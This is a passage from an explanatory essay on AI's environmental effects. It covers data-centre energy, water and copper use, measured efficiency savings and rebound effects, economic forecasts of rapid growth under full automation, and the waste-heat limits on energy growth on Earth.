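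Much of this electricity is used for work other than AI, such as storing files and running websites. Data centres built mainly for AI used about 150 TWh in 2025, but that was 50% more than in 2024, and the IEA expects them to account for about half of the total by 2030.

The IEA finds that the energy used per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Google reported that its median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours in 2025, one thirty-third of what it used a year earlier. If AI answered ten billion questions a day, about as many as people ask search engines, and each used one watt-hour, about four times Google's figure, the total would be less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use.

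Generating a video, or having an AI agent work through a long task, can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short answer. If one in a hundred of those ten billion requests used a thousand times as much, they would add 36 TWh, ten times as much as all the short answers. As of spring 2026, none of the companies that publish energy figures per prompt had said how they would divide their planned capacity among such uses, which makes forecasts for the 2030s much less reliable than the one for 2025.

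### Emissions, water and materials

Generating electricity for data centres emits about 175 million tonnes of CO2 a year, just under 0.5% of the world's fossil emissions. The IEA expects this to double by 2035, to around 2% of emissions from power generation. Rather than wait for a grid connection, some American developers are building their own gas-fired plants, and the agency thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of these could be supplying data centres by 2030. If they ran two-thirds of the time, they would emit roughly 35 to 65 million tonnes a year.

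These figures leave out the making of chips, servers and buildings. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reports that in many studies manufacturing and construction account for 30 to 50% of emissions over the equipment's life, though with a lot of uncertainty. On that basis, data centres' full emissions today would be 250 to 350 million tonnes a year, still less than 1% of the world's fossil emissions.

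AI's water use has been projected but rarely measured. Luna Carmeno and colleagues cite a projection that AI will withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres by 2027. The world withdraws about 4,000 billion a year, so AI's share would be 0.1 to 0.2%, and power stations return much of the water they withdraw for cooling. Estimates for a single response vary widely. Carmeno and colleagues give about half a litre for every 10 to 50 responses, or 10 to 50 millilitres each, while Google's 2025 figure for its median prompt was 0.26 millilitres. The higher estimate is for an older model and includes water used at power stations, which Google leaves out.

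The water limit that matters is usually that of a particular river or aquifer, so a share of world water use is not very informative. Companies often build data centres in dry regions, where they compete with local people for water. Chip factories also withdraw millions of litres of water a day and produce toxic waste.

Materials are among the least studied parts of AI's direct demand. Copper use can be estimated roughly from one Microsoft data centre in Chicago, which reportedly needed 27 tonnes per megawatt. The IEA expects the world to add about 112 gigawatts of data-centre capacity between 2025 and 2030, which at the same rate would take about 3 million tonnes of copper, or 600,000 tonnes a year. That is under 3% of world mine production, so data centres would add to any copper shortage but are unlikely to be its main cause. The damage from mining cobalt or rare earths for servers is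 harder to estimate, and models whose makers have disclosed nothing about their environmental effects account for 84% of the use of leading language models.

### Savings that companies have measured

The most convincing evidence that AI can save energy comes from trials that compare it with the existing controls at the same site. DeepMind, an AI company, and Trane, a building equipment maker, tested a learning program against Trane's own controller on the cooling systems at two commercial sites. With the program in control, cooling used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. The savings applied only to cooling, and two sites are too few to represent all buildings.

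Reported savings from AI vary widely. Figures collected by He and colleagues range from 8 to 40% for AI that manages buildings and from 10 to 40% for pilot projects that use AI to control industrial processes. Route-planning software saved the delivery company UPS 8 to 10%. The upper ends of these ranges probably overstate what an ordinary factory would save, because wasteful sites can save more than well-run ones and companies have little reason to publish failed pilots. The IEA expects existing AI tools to cut energy costs by only 3 to 10 percentage points in energy-intensive industries such as steel, where managers have been trying to save fuel for decades.

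In power grids, AI often helps by changing when people use electricity. It manages 1.5 million heating and cooling devices in 250,000 buildings across eight European countries, and can reduce demand by 2 gigawatts when the grid is short of power. The buildings may use just as much electricity over the day, but the grid needs fewer gas plants on standby. In Chile, AI forecasts up to 15% more accurate than the previous industry standard have helped grid operators waste less wind power. Neither example includes a measured reduction in emissions.

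Materials research is further from producing measured savings. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, working with Microsoft, used AI to predict the properties of possible battery materials 1,500 times faster than the usual calculations. One candidate material might reduce the lithium in a battery by about 70%. Researchers still have to show that a battery made from it would be cheap, safe and durable, and many promising materials fail at that stage.

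### How much AI could save

The IEA estimates that known AI applications could save 13.5 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3% of the energy that the world's consumers use. That equals 3,750 TWh, roughly three times the electricity that data centres use that year in the agency's central scenario. Achieving a third of the potential savings would therefore about match the data centres' use. The comparison slightly favours AI, because generating one unit of electricity can take two or more units of fuel.

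This estimate assumes that companies everywhere copy the successful cases. The IEA does not include it in its main energy scenarios, and names several obstacles to such wide adoption. Energy companies most often cite a lack of digital skills. Many utilities also earn a regulated profit on the equipment they buy, so they would rather build a new power line than pay for software that makes it unnecessary.

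Estimates of avoided emissions depend on even more assumptions. In 2025 the IEA estimated that widespread use of existing AI applications could cut emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2035. It describes such reductions as far larger than the emissions from data centres, but warns that rebound could undercut them. The economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues estimated in the same year that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 in power, road transport and food alone. At the top of that range, more than half of the reduction depends on people switching from meat and dairy to alternatives that AI has helped to improve.

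A country could have many of these savings without most of the new data centres, so it is misleading to treat the savings as an offset for the electricity that data centres use. Much of the software that manages buildings or forecasts the wind is small and uses methods older than chatbots. Specialised scientific models also tend to need only a tiny fraction of the computing power of the largest language models. Large models might still contribute indirectly, by helping engineers write the software or by speeding up research.

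### The rebound effect

When a machine needs less energy, it becomes cheaper to run, and people may run it more. The rebound effect is the share of the expected saving that they lose in this way:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

If a new boiler is expected to save 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year but the household turns up the heating and saves only 700, the rebound is 30%. If the rebound exceeds 100%, energy use rises, which economists call backfire.

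The size of the effect depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. If efficiency improves by a factor of k and energy is the only cost, the price falls to 1/k of what it was, demand grows by a factor of k^e, and energy use changes by a factor of k^(e−1). The table shows the results when efficiency doubles, which would halve energy use if demand didn't respond. In the last two columns, energy is a fifth of the cost, so the price falls by 10%.

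| Elasticity of demand | Energy use if energy is the whole cost | Rebound | Energy use if energy is a fifth of the cost | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −50% | 0% | −50% | 0% |
| 0.3 | −38% | 23% | −48% | 3% |
| 1 | no change | 100% | −44% | 11% |
| 1.2 | +15% | 130% | −43% | 13% |

Energy is a small part of the cost of most things, so on this arithmetic backfire should be rare. But AI can also reduce the cost of labour, which is usually much larger. Suppose a delivery firm spends 20% of its costs on fuel, 50% on drivers and 30% on everything else. If AI halves both the fuel and the driver cost of each delivery, the total cost per delivery falls by 35%. With an elasticity of 1.2, deliveries rise by 68%, so fuel use falls by only 16% instead of 50%. If AI halved the driver cost but saved no fuel, fuel use would rise by 41%. Economists would call much of this extra fuel use ordinary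 growth rather than rebound, but it has the same effect on the atmosphere.

People can also spend the money they save on something else that uses energy, such as a flight. *Expert Assessment* (2025), which collects specialists' views of AI's environmental risks, adds a "spare time" rebound, in which the owner of a household robot spends the time it frees on travel or shopping. The IEA's example of rebound is people switching from public transport to self-driving cars.

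### Jevons and the chips

The idea of rebound goes back to the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that more efficient engines would not make Britain's coal last longer. His best example was the Scottish iron industry, where the coal needed to make a tonne of iron fell by more than two-thirds between 1830 and 1863, yet total coal use rose tenfold. If both figures are right, iron output grew more than thirtyfold.

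But the rise in coal use shows backfire only if efficiency caused it. Britain was building railways and steamships during those years and would have needed far more iron anyway. The new furnaces also let ironmasters use local ore and coal that had been hard to use in smelting, so the furnaces would have cut costs even if they had saved no fuel. Jevons showed that efficiency and coal use can rise together, which is a weaker claim than the Jevons paradox, that greater efficiency causes the rise in use.

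Computing raises the same difficulty. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) reports that data centres' workload grew by 340% between 2015 and 2022, while their energy use grew by 20 to 70%. Energy per unit of work therefore fell by 61 to 73%. The recent figures for AI are more extreme. If energy per task fell tenfold in 2025 while AI centres used 50% more electricity, they must have done about fifteen times as much work, measured in tasks of the same kind. Taken at face value, these figures imply an elasticity of about 1.2, which is enough for backfire.

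Demand for AI grew partly because the models became able to do more and because investors were willing to pay for data centres before customers had filled them. Lower electricity bills cannot have caused much of the boom. An AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt to build and equip, while a kilowatt of power running non-stop for five years costs about $3,500 at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. Advances that save electricity affect demand mainly because they also get more work out of each expensive chip. Better cooling alone does not do this and would cause little rebound, but a better algorithm might cause a lot.

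### Estimates for whole economies

To estimate the total rebound, economists have to follow an efficiency gain through every industry, and most do this with computer models of an economy's markets. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) cites an estimate of about 37% in the short run and 38% in the long run for innovations in the oil industry, and another estimate of 87% for Spain. In the Spanish study, a gain that should have saved 5% of energy would save only about 0.65% in the long run. In 2021, Stephan Bruns and colleagues used statistics on the American economy instead of a market model and found a rebound of around 100% within about four years.

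Critics think the larger figures are exaggerated. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2013 that the rebound effect was "overplayed" and unlikely to exceed about 60%, even including its effects on the whole economy. A weakness of the market models is that their results depend on how easily they let firms substitute energy for labour and machines. This is a version of the elasticity that determines whether capital can replace nature. Statistical studies avoid an assumption about substitution but have to separate the effect of efficiency gains from other influences on energy use, such as recessions and oil price changes.

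Rebound usually benefits the people concerned, who get a warmer house or a longer trip for the same money, so the lost savings are not pure waste. But these benefits do not help a society stay below a fixed limit, because the extra CO2 does the same damage regardless. A rebound of 60% still leaves 40% of the saving, which makes efficiency worth having, but a government that relies on it to hit a target should expect to miss unless something else, such as a cap, limits total emissions.

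### Putting savings and rebound together

He and colleagues attempted the calculation for American businesses. They started from published scores for how many of each occupation's tasks AI could speed up, and used these to estimate how much of the energy in commercial buildings, factories and freight AI might affect. The answer was about a third of the 10,500 TWh that these sectors use each year, counting all fuels. They then applied a simple formula:

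change in energy use = αE × [(1 − η)(1 + ε) − 1] + new uses

Here E is the energy use that AI could affect, α is how far firms have adopted AI, η is the share of energy saved per unit of activity, and ε is the rise in activity caused by lower costs. If AI cuts energy use per unit of activity by 20%, total energy use rises once activity grows by more than 25%.

With full adoption, commercial buildings would use about 65 TWh less a year, industry 365 TWh more and transport 330 TWh more. The total would rise by about 630 TWh, with a 90% range of 150 to 1,200. The central estimate is about three and a half times what American data centres used in 2023.

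Whether the study finds a rise or a fall in energy use depends heavily on the assumption that activity in industry and freight responds to lower costs about four times as strongly as activity in commercial buildings. At the midpoints of the study's ranges, AI saves about 20% of the energy per unit of freight, but freight activity rises by 72%, so energy use rises by 38%. If freight responded only as strongly as commercial buildings, activity would rise by 18% and energy use would fall by 5%. He and colleagues took their ranges from research on earlier technologies, including forecasts for self-driving taxis, because nobody has yet estimated AI's own rebound in these sectors. A more cautious reading of that research still gave a total increase of about 320 TWh, half the original figure.

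The IEA calculated that if AI made the world economy 1.3 to 3.8% larger by 2035, energy demand would be 6 to 19 exajoules higher. Much of the extra income would go to rich countries and to services, which use relatively little energy. These increases in output are small compared with what full automation might bring.

The IEA warns against adding its estimates together, since it has much better evidence on data centres than on growth or savings. A rough sum still shows how uncertain the net effect on energy use is. Data centres would use 3 to 6 exajoules in 2035. If the full 13.5 exajoules of savings were achieved, the net effect, including AI-driven growth, would be anywhere between a fall of 4 exajoules and a rise of 11. If only half of the savings were achieved, energy use would rise in every case. The IEA also finds that energy policy and technology affect future demand much more than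 any growth that AI causes, which is a good reason not to treat either outcome as fixed.

### AI for drilling and advertising

Some uses of AI increase environmental damage by working as their buyers intend. Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling "AI against sustainability"*, argue that research has neglected these uses because it concentrates on either the footprint of the computers or applications meant to help the environment. They cite an industry analysis in which AI and other digital tools cut the cost of producing oil and gas by 10 to 20%.

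When AI lowers the cost of extracting oil, more fields become profitable. If oil sells for $60 a barrel, a field where each barrel costs $70 to produce will not be developed. Cutting that cost by 15% brings it to $59.50, just below the selling price. The extra supply also lowers the price a little, so people burn more oil, although some of the new oil only displaces oil from elsewhere. AI could make deep-sea mining profitable in the same way. AI also lowers the cost of wind and solar power, so its effect on emissions depends on whether fossil fuels or renewables benefit more.

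Kunkel and colleagues cite a study of investment in 2022, which found that the digital sector invested four times as much in oil and gas as in renewable and nuclear energy. The figure covers digital technology in general and predates most of the AI boom. It also doesn't measure how much extra fuel extraction the investment caused.

AI can also increase demand through advertising. It helps companies show people products they are likely to buy, and if this raises total spending, resource use rises too. The size of this effect is unclear, because much advertising only moves customers from one brand to another. A shopper who switches to a different brand of trainers adds no demand unless they buy more pairs than they otherwise would have.

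### What researchers have studied

The systematic review by Luna Carmeno and colleagues is the broadest survey of this research. They screened 6,655 records and kept 1,291 studies, of which 523 dealt with the environment. Of these, 82% presented AI's effects as mainly positive and 8% as negative.

That is a count of papers, so it is weak evidence of the balance of effects in the world. A study of a program that saves 10% of one building's energy counts as much as a study of global electricity demand. Many of the studies also examined tools designed to help the environment, so a favourable result was likely. Among the environmental studies, 58% looked at particular applications, and 92% of those were positive. Only 11% looked at wider effects on behaviour and the economy, and 53% of those were positive. Energy and CO2 accounted for 72% of the environmental research, while fewer than 5% of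 the studies covered water.

Luna Carmeno and colleagues attribute the optimism to the large number of application studies, but that explains only part of it. Of the remaining studies, on the footprint of computing itself, 69% were positive, often because they reported efficiency gains. Even if all three groups had equal weight, about 71% of the literature would be favourable. The reviewers searched databases only up to the end of 2024, before AI agents were in wide use, although they added some later work by following citations.

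The gap in the evidence on rebound is more serious. Luna Carmeno and colleagues report that 31% of the studies of wider effects discuss rebound, about 18 of the 523 papers reviewed, and that most research at that level is conceptual. They list measuring rebound as future work. *Expert Assessment* describes rebound as one of the best-supported mechanisms by which AI could harm the environment, but that support comes from research on rebound in general, in areas such as cars and heating. Rebound from AI is plausible, but there is no reliable estimate of its size. The reviewers also found no study that explicitly tested whether AI strengthens high-emission industries such as fossil fuels.

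To measure the rebound, researchers would have to track the prices, output and total energy use of firms that adopt AI and compare them with those of similar firms that do not. Measuring only the energy saved by each machine would miss the energy used by extra machines. He and colleagues want national energy surveys to start recording where firms use AI, which would make that comparison possible.

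## How fast fully automated production could grow

The IEA's estimates of extra energy demand assume that AI makes the world economy at most 3.8% larger by 2035. Some researchers expect far more growth if developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any cognitive work a person can. AGI could also control robots, which could build more robots, computers and factories without human labour. These researchers call the very fast growth of physical output that might follow an "industrial explosion". It would make throughput much harder to hold level.

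### Why labour limits growth

Adding machines to an economy without adding workers raises output less and less, just as a bakery with ten bakers gains little from a fiftieth oven. If capital accounts for a third of output in a Cobb-Douglas function, doubling the number of machines raises output by only 26%. But the cost of replacing worn-out machines doubles, so as machines accumulate, replacement eventually uses up everything the economy saves. Standard growth theory therefore holds that rich countries need new ideas to keep growing. According to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), the United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and spends most of the rest on replacing old capital.

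If machines could do every job, factories could produce the workforce too. Doubling the number of machines would then roughly double output, and growth would depend on how quickly machines could build more machines. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research, whereas automating research alone might not.

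A small example shows how to calculate the speed of copying. Suppose an economy has 150 identical machines. In a year, one machine can either build one new machine or make 20 tonnes of steel, and each new machine contains 10 tonnes of steel. If 100 machines build and 50 make steel, the economy makes 1,000 tonnes of steel and turns all of it into 100 new machines. A tenth of the old machines wear out, so 15 of the new ones are replacements and the other 85 add to the stock, which is growing at a rate of 57% a year. Because new machines start work at once and help to build others, the stock doubles in about 1.2 years.

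Any other division of the work is slower. If 110 machines build new machines and 40 make steel, for example, there is only enough steel for 80 new machines.

Labour and resources can both slow this economy's growth. If each machine needs an operator and there are only 150 people, the 85 extra machines stand idle. If the economy builds a robot operator for every machine, and each robot takes a tenth as much work and steel to build as a machine, the growth rate falls only to 51%. If poorer ore doubles the machinery needed for each tonne of steel, the growth rate in the original example falls from 57% to 40%.

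### Binder's estimate

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, did this calculation for the American economy in a 2026 series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. It divides the economy into 398 sectors instead of two. The data come mainly from input-output tables for 2017, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. Binder added figures on how much equipment each industry owns and how quickly it wears out, and then looked for the fastest growth that satisfies

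x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of what each sector produces in a year. Ax is the material that production uses up, such as the steel in a car. Dx replaces worn-out capital, and gBx is the new capital that every sector needs to grow at rate g. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest possible g and the mix of industries that achieves it.

Binder added two sectors to replace workers, one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. A robot costs $30,000 in the central case. If it works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. An eight-chip server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the building and power supply, replaces more than a hundred workers. The number of workers replaced depends on an estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain,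 and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000.

The doubling time in the table lengthens as the calculation becomes more realistic. In the middle column, plants run day and night, as in a wartime emergency, with normal stops for maintenance, while in the last column they never stop. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between these two cases.

| Added to the calculation | Doubling time, emergency use | Doubling time, continuous use |
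|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 10 months | 6 months |
| The economy has to build robots and data centres | 11 months | 7 months |
| Mining needs twice as much capital | 12 months | 7 months |
| New equipment takes a month to start work, buildings six | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

Without consumption, output therefore doubles in about 1.2 years at emergency use and nine months at continuous use. With consumption, doubling takes about 2.2 years and 1.2 years respectively. None of these figures includes new technology beyond the AI and robots.

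The result is fairly robust to construction delays. Even if buildings took two years on average to become useful and equipment took six months, output would double in about a year and a half, before allowing for consumption. The cost of machine labour matters more than Binder suggests. The 2026 essay says that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would make no significant difference, but in the series' own figures it lengthens the doubling time at emergency use from 11 to 18 months. A tenfold error in estimated computing needs is quite possible because the brain estimate is so uncertain.

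Today's economy also could not grow this fast straight away, because it has the wrong mix of industries. Machinery is about 1% of American output, but would be 17% in the fastest-growing economy. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change while maintaining people's present consumption. In the model, energy output, the slowest of the essential sectors to expand, takes about four years to double and a little over two years to double again. The number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year.

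The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* lets producers choose methods that suit cheap labour, and finds doubling times of four to eight months. Companies have spent decades replacing workers with expensive machines, which raises output per worker but ties up more capital. A 1947 steel mill employed more people and needed less equipment per tonne, so its methods would spread faster than modern ones if robots provided cheap labour. Producers in a fast-growing economy would also choose cheap equipment that wears out soon, since a machine built to last thirty years would be a negligible part of a far larger economy for nearly all its life. These results are less certain because they extrapolate from small changes in wages to a near-total collapse in the cost of labour.

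### Metals, fossil fuels and solar panels

As the copper figures suggested, metal scarcity has little effect on Binder's estimate. Allowing for poorer ores in every kind of metal mine lowers the estimated growth rate of 79% by about two percentage points.

Oil is a much tighter limit. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that around 500 billion went into building today's capital stock. Quadrupling that stock would therefore use all the remaining oil, even if nobody burned any for driving or heating. With those uses included, oil could support only about a doubling. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal would last longer.

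Burning that coal would severely damage the climate long before the coal ran out. The same method gives an estimate of about 130 billion tonnes of coal used to build today's capital stock. Building a second stock this way would release roughly 260 billion tonnes of CO2 from coal alone, far more than the 130 to 150 billion tonnes left in the carbon budget for 1.5°C.

A clean economy would grow more slowly with current technology. If solar panels with four hours of battery storage supplied all the energy, at the costs expected for 2030, the doubling time at emergency use would be 18 months instead of 11, before accounting for construction delays and consumption. With nuclear power, it would be 17 months. Four hours of storage would not last through a winter night, so growth would be slower still with a reliable solar grid.

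The headline doubling time of 1.2 years is therefore too short for an economy that protects the climate. The estimate accounts for the switch away from fossil fuels only by doubling the capital needed for mining, which adds about a month. Binder acknowledges in the later essay that an electrified economy would take closer to two years to double than one. If people also consumed part of its output, doubling would probably take more than three years.

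Solar power is slow to expand because panels take so much energy to make. If a panel takes 100 units of energy to make and yields 10 units a day, it takes ten days to generate that much, so the stock of panels can't grow by more than 10% a day even if nothing else limits it. Today's solar power stations take about 1.6 years to generate as much energy as they and their suppliers use, which limits growth to about 64% a year.

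In the fourth part of the series, Binder estimates that a complete redesign could shorten the repayment time to about ten days. The design would use thin-film panels built to last one year instead of twenty-five, power lines 1,000 km long, and batteries for the night. Allowing for the factories and delays in building them, Binder estimates that energy supply could double in about 16 days, or perhaps a month with slower transport. The design relies on perovskite solar cells, which nobody yet makes on a large scale.

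That limit applies only to energy supply, and the economy as a whole would grow more slowly. Even if energy were free, today's methods of making steel and machine tools would keep the doubling time above five months. Short-lived panels would also require much more material. By Binder's figures, a system large enough to meet the world's present energy use would contain about 16 million tonnes of copper. Replacing the system every year would take about 70% of the copper the world's mines now produce, unless the metal were recycled.

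### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Binder starts from full automation. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how an economy might reach that point and what might follow.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, who might wear cameras and earphones so that it could watch and advise them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could increase physical output about tenfold. In their estimate, more productive workers would double output, better-run companies would triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double it again. In the second stage, robots take over the physical work, and their number doubles in about a year. In the third stage, machines built on a very small scale double in number in days or weeks.

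The tenfold gain looks too high. The tripling assumes that AI could make an average company as productive as a top one, but some of the gap between them comes from location, pricing and measurement error. The third part of Binder's series draws on research finding that management, research spending, computing and education together explain only about a third of the productivity gap between factories.

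The estimate for robots is better supported. American manufacturers add about $2.6 trillion of value a year using $5.4 trillion of capital, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less because AI would manage the factories better and run them day and night. They credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting this method, so their agreement with Binder is not independent confirmation.

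The evidence for the last stage is that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, which shows that complicated things can copy themselves quickly. But rats grow from food that other organisms have already made, and they cannot build industrial facilities such as chip factories. Davidson and Hadshar call their note rough and say they are less confident than usual in its conclusions.

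### Forecasts that disagree by a factor of hundreds

Most economists expect AI to have far smaller effects. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimates that it will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. If AI cut costs by 13% on tasks that made up 5% of the economy, productivity would rise by 0.65%. This method is reasonable for a tool with limited uses, but it has little bearing on what would happen if AI could do every task, because the result depends almost entirely on the share of tasks assumed at the start.

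The table compares the main forecasts. The figures for Korinek and Suh and for Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, come from O'Neill and colleagues.

| Forecast | Effect on growth |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Less than 0.1 percentage points a year for ten years |
| Jones and Tonetti, if AI continues past patterns | Growth reaches 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation over 20 years | Growth rises to 18% a year by 2045 |
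| Aschenbrenner | 30% a year or more by the end of the decade |
| Binder, after full automation and with consumption | Physical output grows by 38 to 77% a year |

The strongest economic argument for slow growth is that some tasks resist automation. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model the economy as a set of tasks that cannot easily replace one another, so the scarcest ones limit total output. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, unlimited output of tasks worth a share s of the economy multiplies total output by 1/(1 − s). Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. Unlimited output of 95% of all tasks would make it twenty times richer, but growth would then stall until somebody automated the rest. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will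 not speed up much until machines do the vast majority of these tasks.

Jones and Tonetti also ran a case in which the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has. In that case, growth accelerates without limit, but not until around 2060. Both dates rest on shaky data, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks industries had automated in the past, a step they call "heroic". In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040, but expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will come sooner.

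Binder has a good reply to the argument about stubborn tasks. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. Growing that much would take five to ten years at the doubling times that allow for consumption. The two sides therefore agree more than their forecasts suggest, but they dispute whether engineers could automate the last tasks within those years. Binder's reply also assumes that displaced workers can learn the remaining jobs, which is doubtful if those jobs need rare skills.

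In two models, growth can surge even with such bottlenecks. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* finds that partial automation could cause a short burst of very fast growth if it happened within about ten years. In a model by Davidson and colleagues, summarised in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), growth can accelerate without limit if automation advances fast enough.

The environmental impact of automation depends partly on which tasks remain hard to automate. Jones and Tonetti's argument is about GDP, which includes childcare, concerts and legal advice. If those stay scarce while robots take over mining and construction, GDP might grow slowly while the use of ore, land and energy rises rapidly. A hard-to-automate task within heavy industry, such as repairing the machines that make chips, would slow the growth of physical output as well.

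### Diminishing returns, demand and chips

Samuel Hammond, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), doubts that growth could stay at 30% a year, partly because new ideas are getting harder to find, with research productivity in the United States halving every thirteen years. This counts against forecasts of ever-accelerating growth but does not affect Binder's estimate, which assumes no research.

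Hammond also expects diminishing returns from adding more AI workers, just as extra migrant workers add little in Qatar. But Qatar's other capital did not keep pace with its workforce, whereas an automated economy would expand its machines, buildings and workforce together. It could not expand land, ore, or the capacity of air and water to absorb waste, so any diminishing returns are likely to come from these natural limits.

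Demand could be a firmer limit. Hammond argues that if the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, production would exceed consumption, profits would collapse, and the result would resemble China's empty cities. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. An economy that doubled every two years would reach that level in about seven years. Growth beyond that would need another motive, such as military competition, which could also make restraint hard to sustain.

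The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* that many machines are already close to their physical limits, since electric motors turn about 90% of their energy into work. He adds that better software would soon run short of hardware and energy. He is right about efficiency, but Binder's economy grows by building more motors rather than more efficient ones. His evidence that computing is slowing down is out of date. The essay held that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had stopped growing after 2018, but it has since grown enormously.

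Chip production is a more serious bottleneck. Advanced chip factories take years to build and depend on lithography machines that only one company makes. Binder answers that chips would be a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could make up for long delays by building extra factories early. That may be true of an economy that has already reorganised for fast growth, but it is less convincing for the first few years. Input-output tables cannot settle this, because they record what chipmakers spend and not how fast anyone could copy their expertise.

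### How far robots have come

Binder's figures apply only once machines can do all industrial work, which they cannot yet do. Binder judges that current AI is not close to AGI. As of August 2026, robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and language models could operate robot arms and fly drones. The Chinese company Unitree was selling a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla was reportedly aiming to sell a full-sized one for $20,000.

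Binder argues that hardware isn't holding robots back. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years, and surgeons and divers do skilled work through remote-controlled machines. Such machines show that a robot can do a job when a person supplies the judgement, but not that AI can supply it reliably in a mine or on a building site, where an error might destroy the equipment. The most recent doubling of the world's robot population took six years, according to Forethought.

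A comment posted with Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, makes the fair point that the calculations show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. Binder accepts that full automation may never come, but insists that anyone who predicts slow growth for that reason is making a claim about technology, not economics.

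### Nature in the input-output tables

The calculation counts only what companies buy, so it leaves out the parts of nature that have no price. Worse ore slows growth because mines need more equipment, but a polluted river, a lost forest or a warmer climate has no effect in the calculation until it raises somebody's costs. The four-to-eight-month doubling times also assume that AI eliminates all regulatory delay, which would include the time governments now spend on environmental review.

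Pollution control might not slow growth much. If cleaner production in the economy of machines and steel needed 20% more machinery for everything, the growth rate would fall from 57% to 46%, and tenfold growth would take five years instead of four. If automated growth were anywhere near this fast, a society could protect its environment very thoroughly with only a short delay.

That works only for damage that equipment can prevent. Land is the clearest exception, because factories can't make more of it. By Binder's figures, covering all the world's land with the redesigned solar power system would supply about 6,000 terawatts. The world now uses about 18 terawatts, and after fewer than six doublings it would need 1,000. The panels would then take up a sixth of all land, more than farmers now use for crops.

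## How waste heat limits growth on Earth

An automated economy that ran short of land for solar panels might turn to nuclear fusion. Based on the figures in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, the oceans hold enough deuterium, the main fusion fuel, to meet today's energy demand for about 25 billion years. But nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and a planet has to warm up to lose heat faster. This waste heat is trivial today, but if energy use kept doubling, even from clean sources, the heat would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable.

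### The heat balance

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. A car engine loses most of its fuel's energy as heat straight away, and the rest goes into pushing air aside, which warms the air as it settles. A computer turns all its electricity into heat. On the blog Do the Math, the physicist Thomas Murphy lists the few exceptions, such as light that escapes into space and the energy stored by lifting materials to the top of a building.

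An efficient machine needs less energy for the same job, but the energy it uses still becomes heat. Power stations add more heat when they generate electricity. Curtis and Lugauer (2025), in *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, note that a typical coal plant releases two kilowatt-hours of heat for each one it delivers as electricity, and that nuclear plants are no better.

A hot pan cools mainly by warming the air around it. The Earth is surrounded by a vacuum, so it can lose heat only by radiation, which rises with the fourth power of its temperature. At a steady temperature, the heat coming in equals the heat going out:

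F + Q = τσT⁴

Here F is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, Q is the heat people add, T is the surface temperature in kelvin and σ is a physical constant. The symbol τ is the share of the surface's radiation that in effect escapes through the atmosphere, about 0.61 today. Greenhouse gases warm the planet by lowering τ, while waste heat warms it by raising Q. The average temperature today is 288 kelvin (15°C). If τ stays the same, the temperature with added heat is 288 × (1 + Q/F)^(1/4).

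The Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts (TW) of sunlight, or 239 watts per square metre. According to Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy*, people used 600 exajoules of energy in 2025. That is a little under 20 TW, or 0.04 watts per square metre. Sunlight therefore supplies about 6,000 times as much heat as people do.

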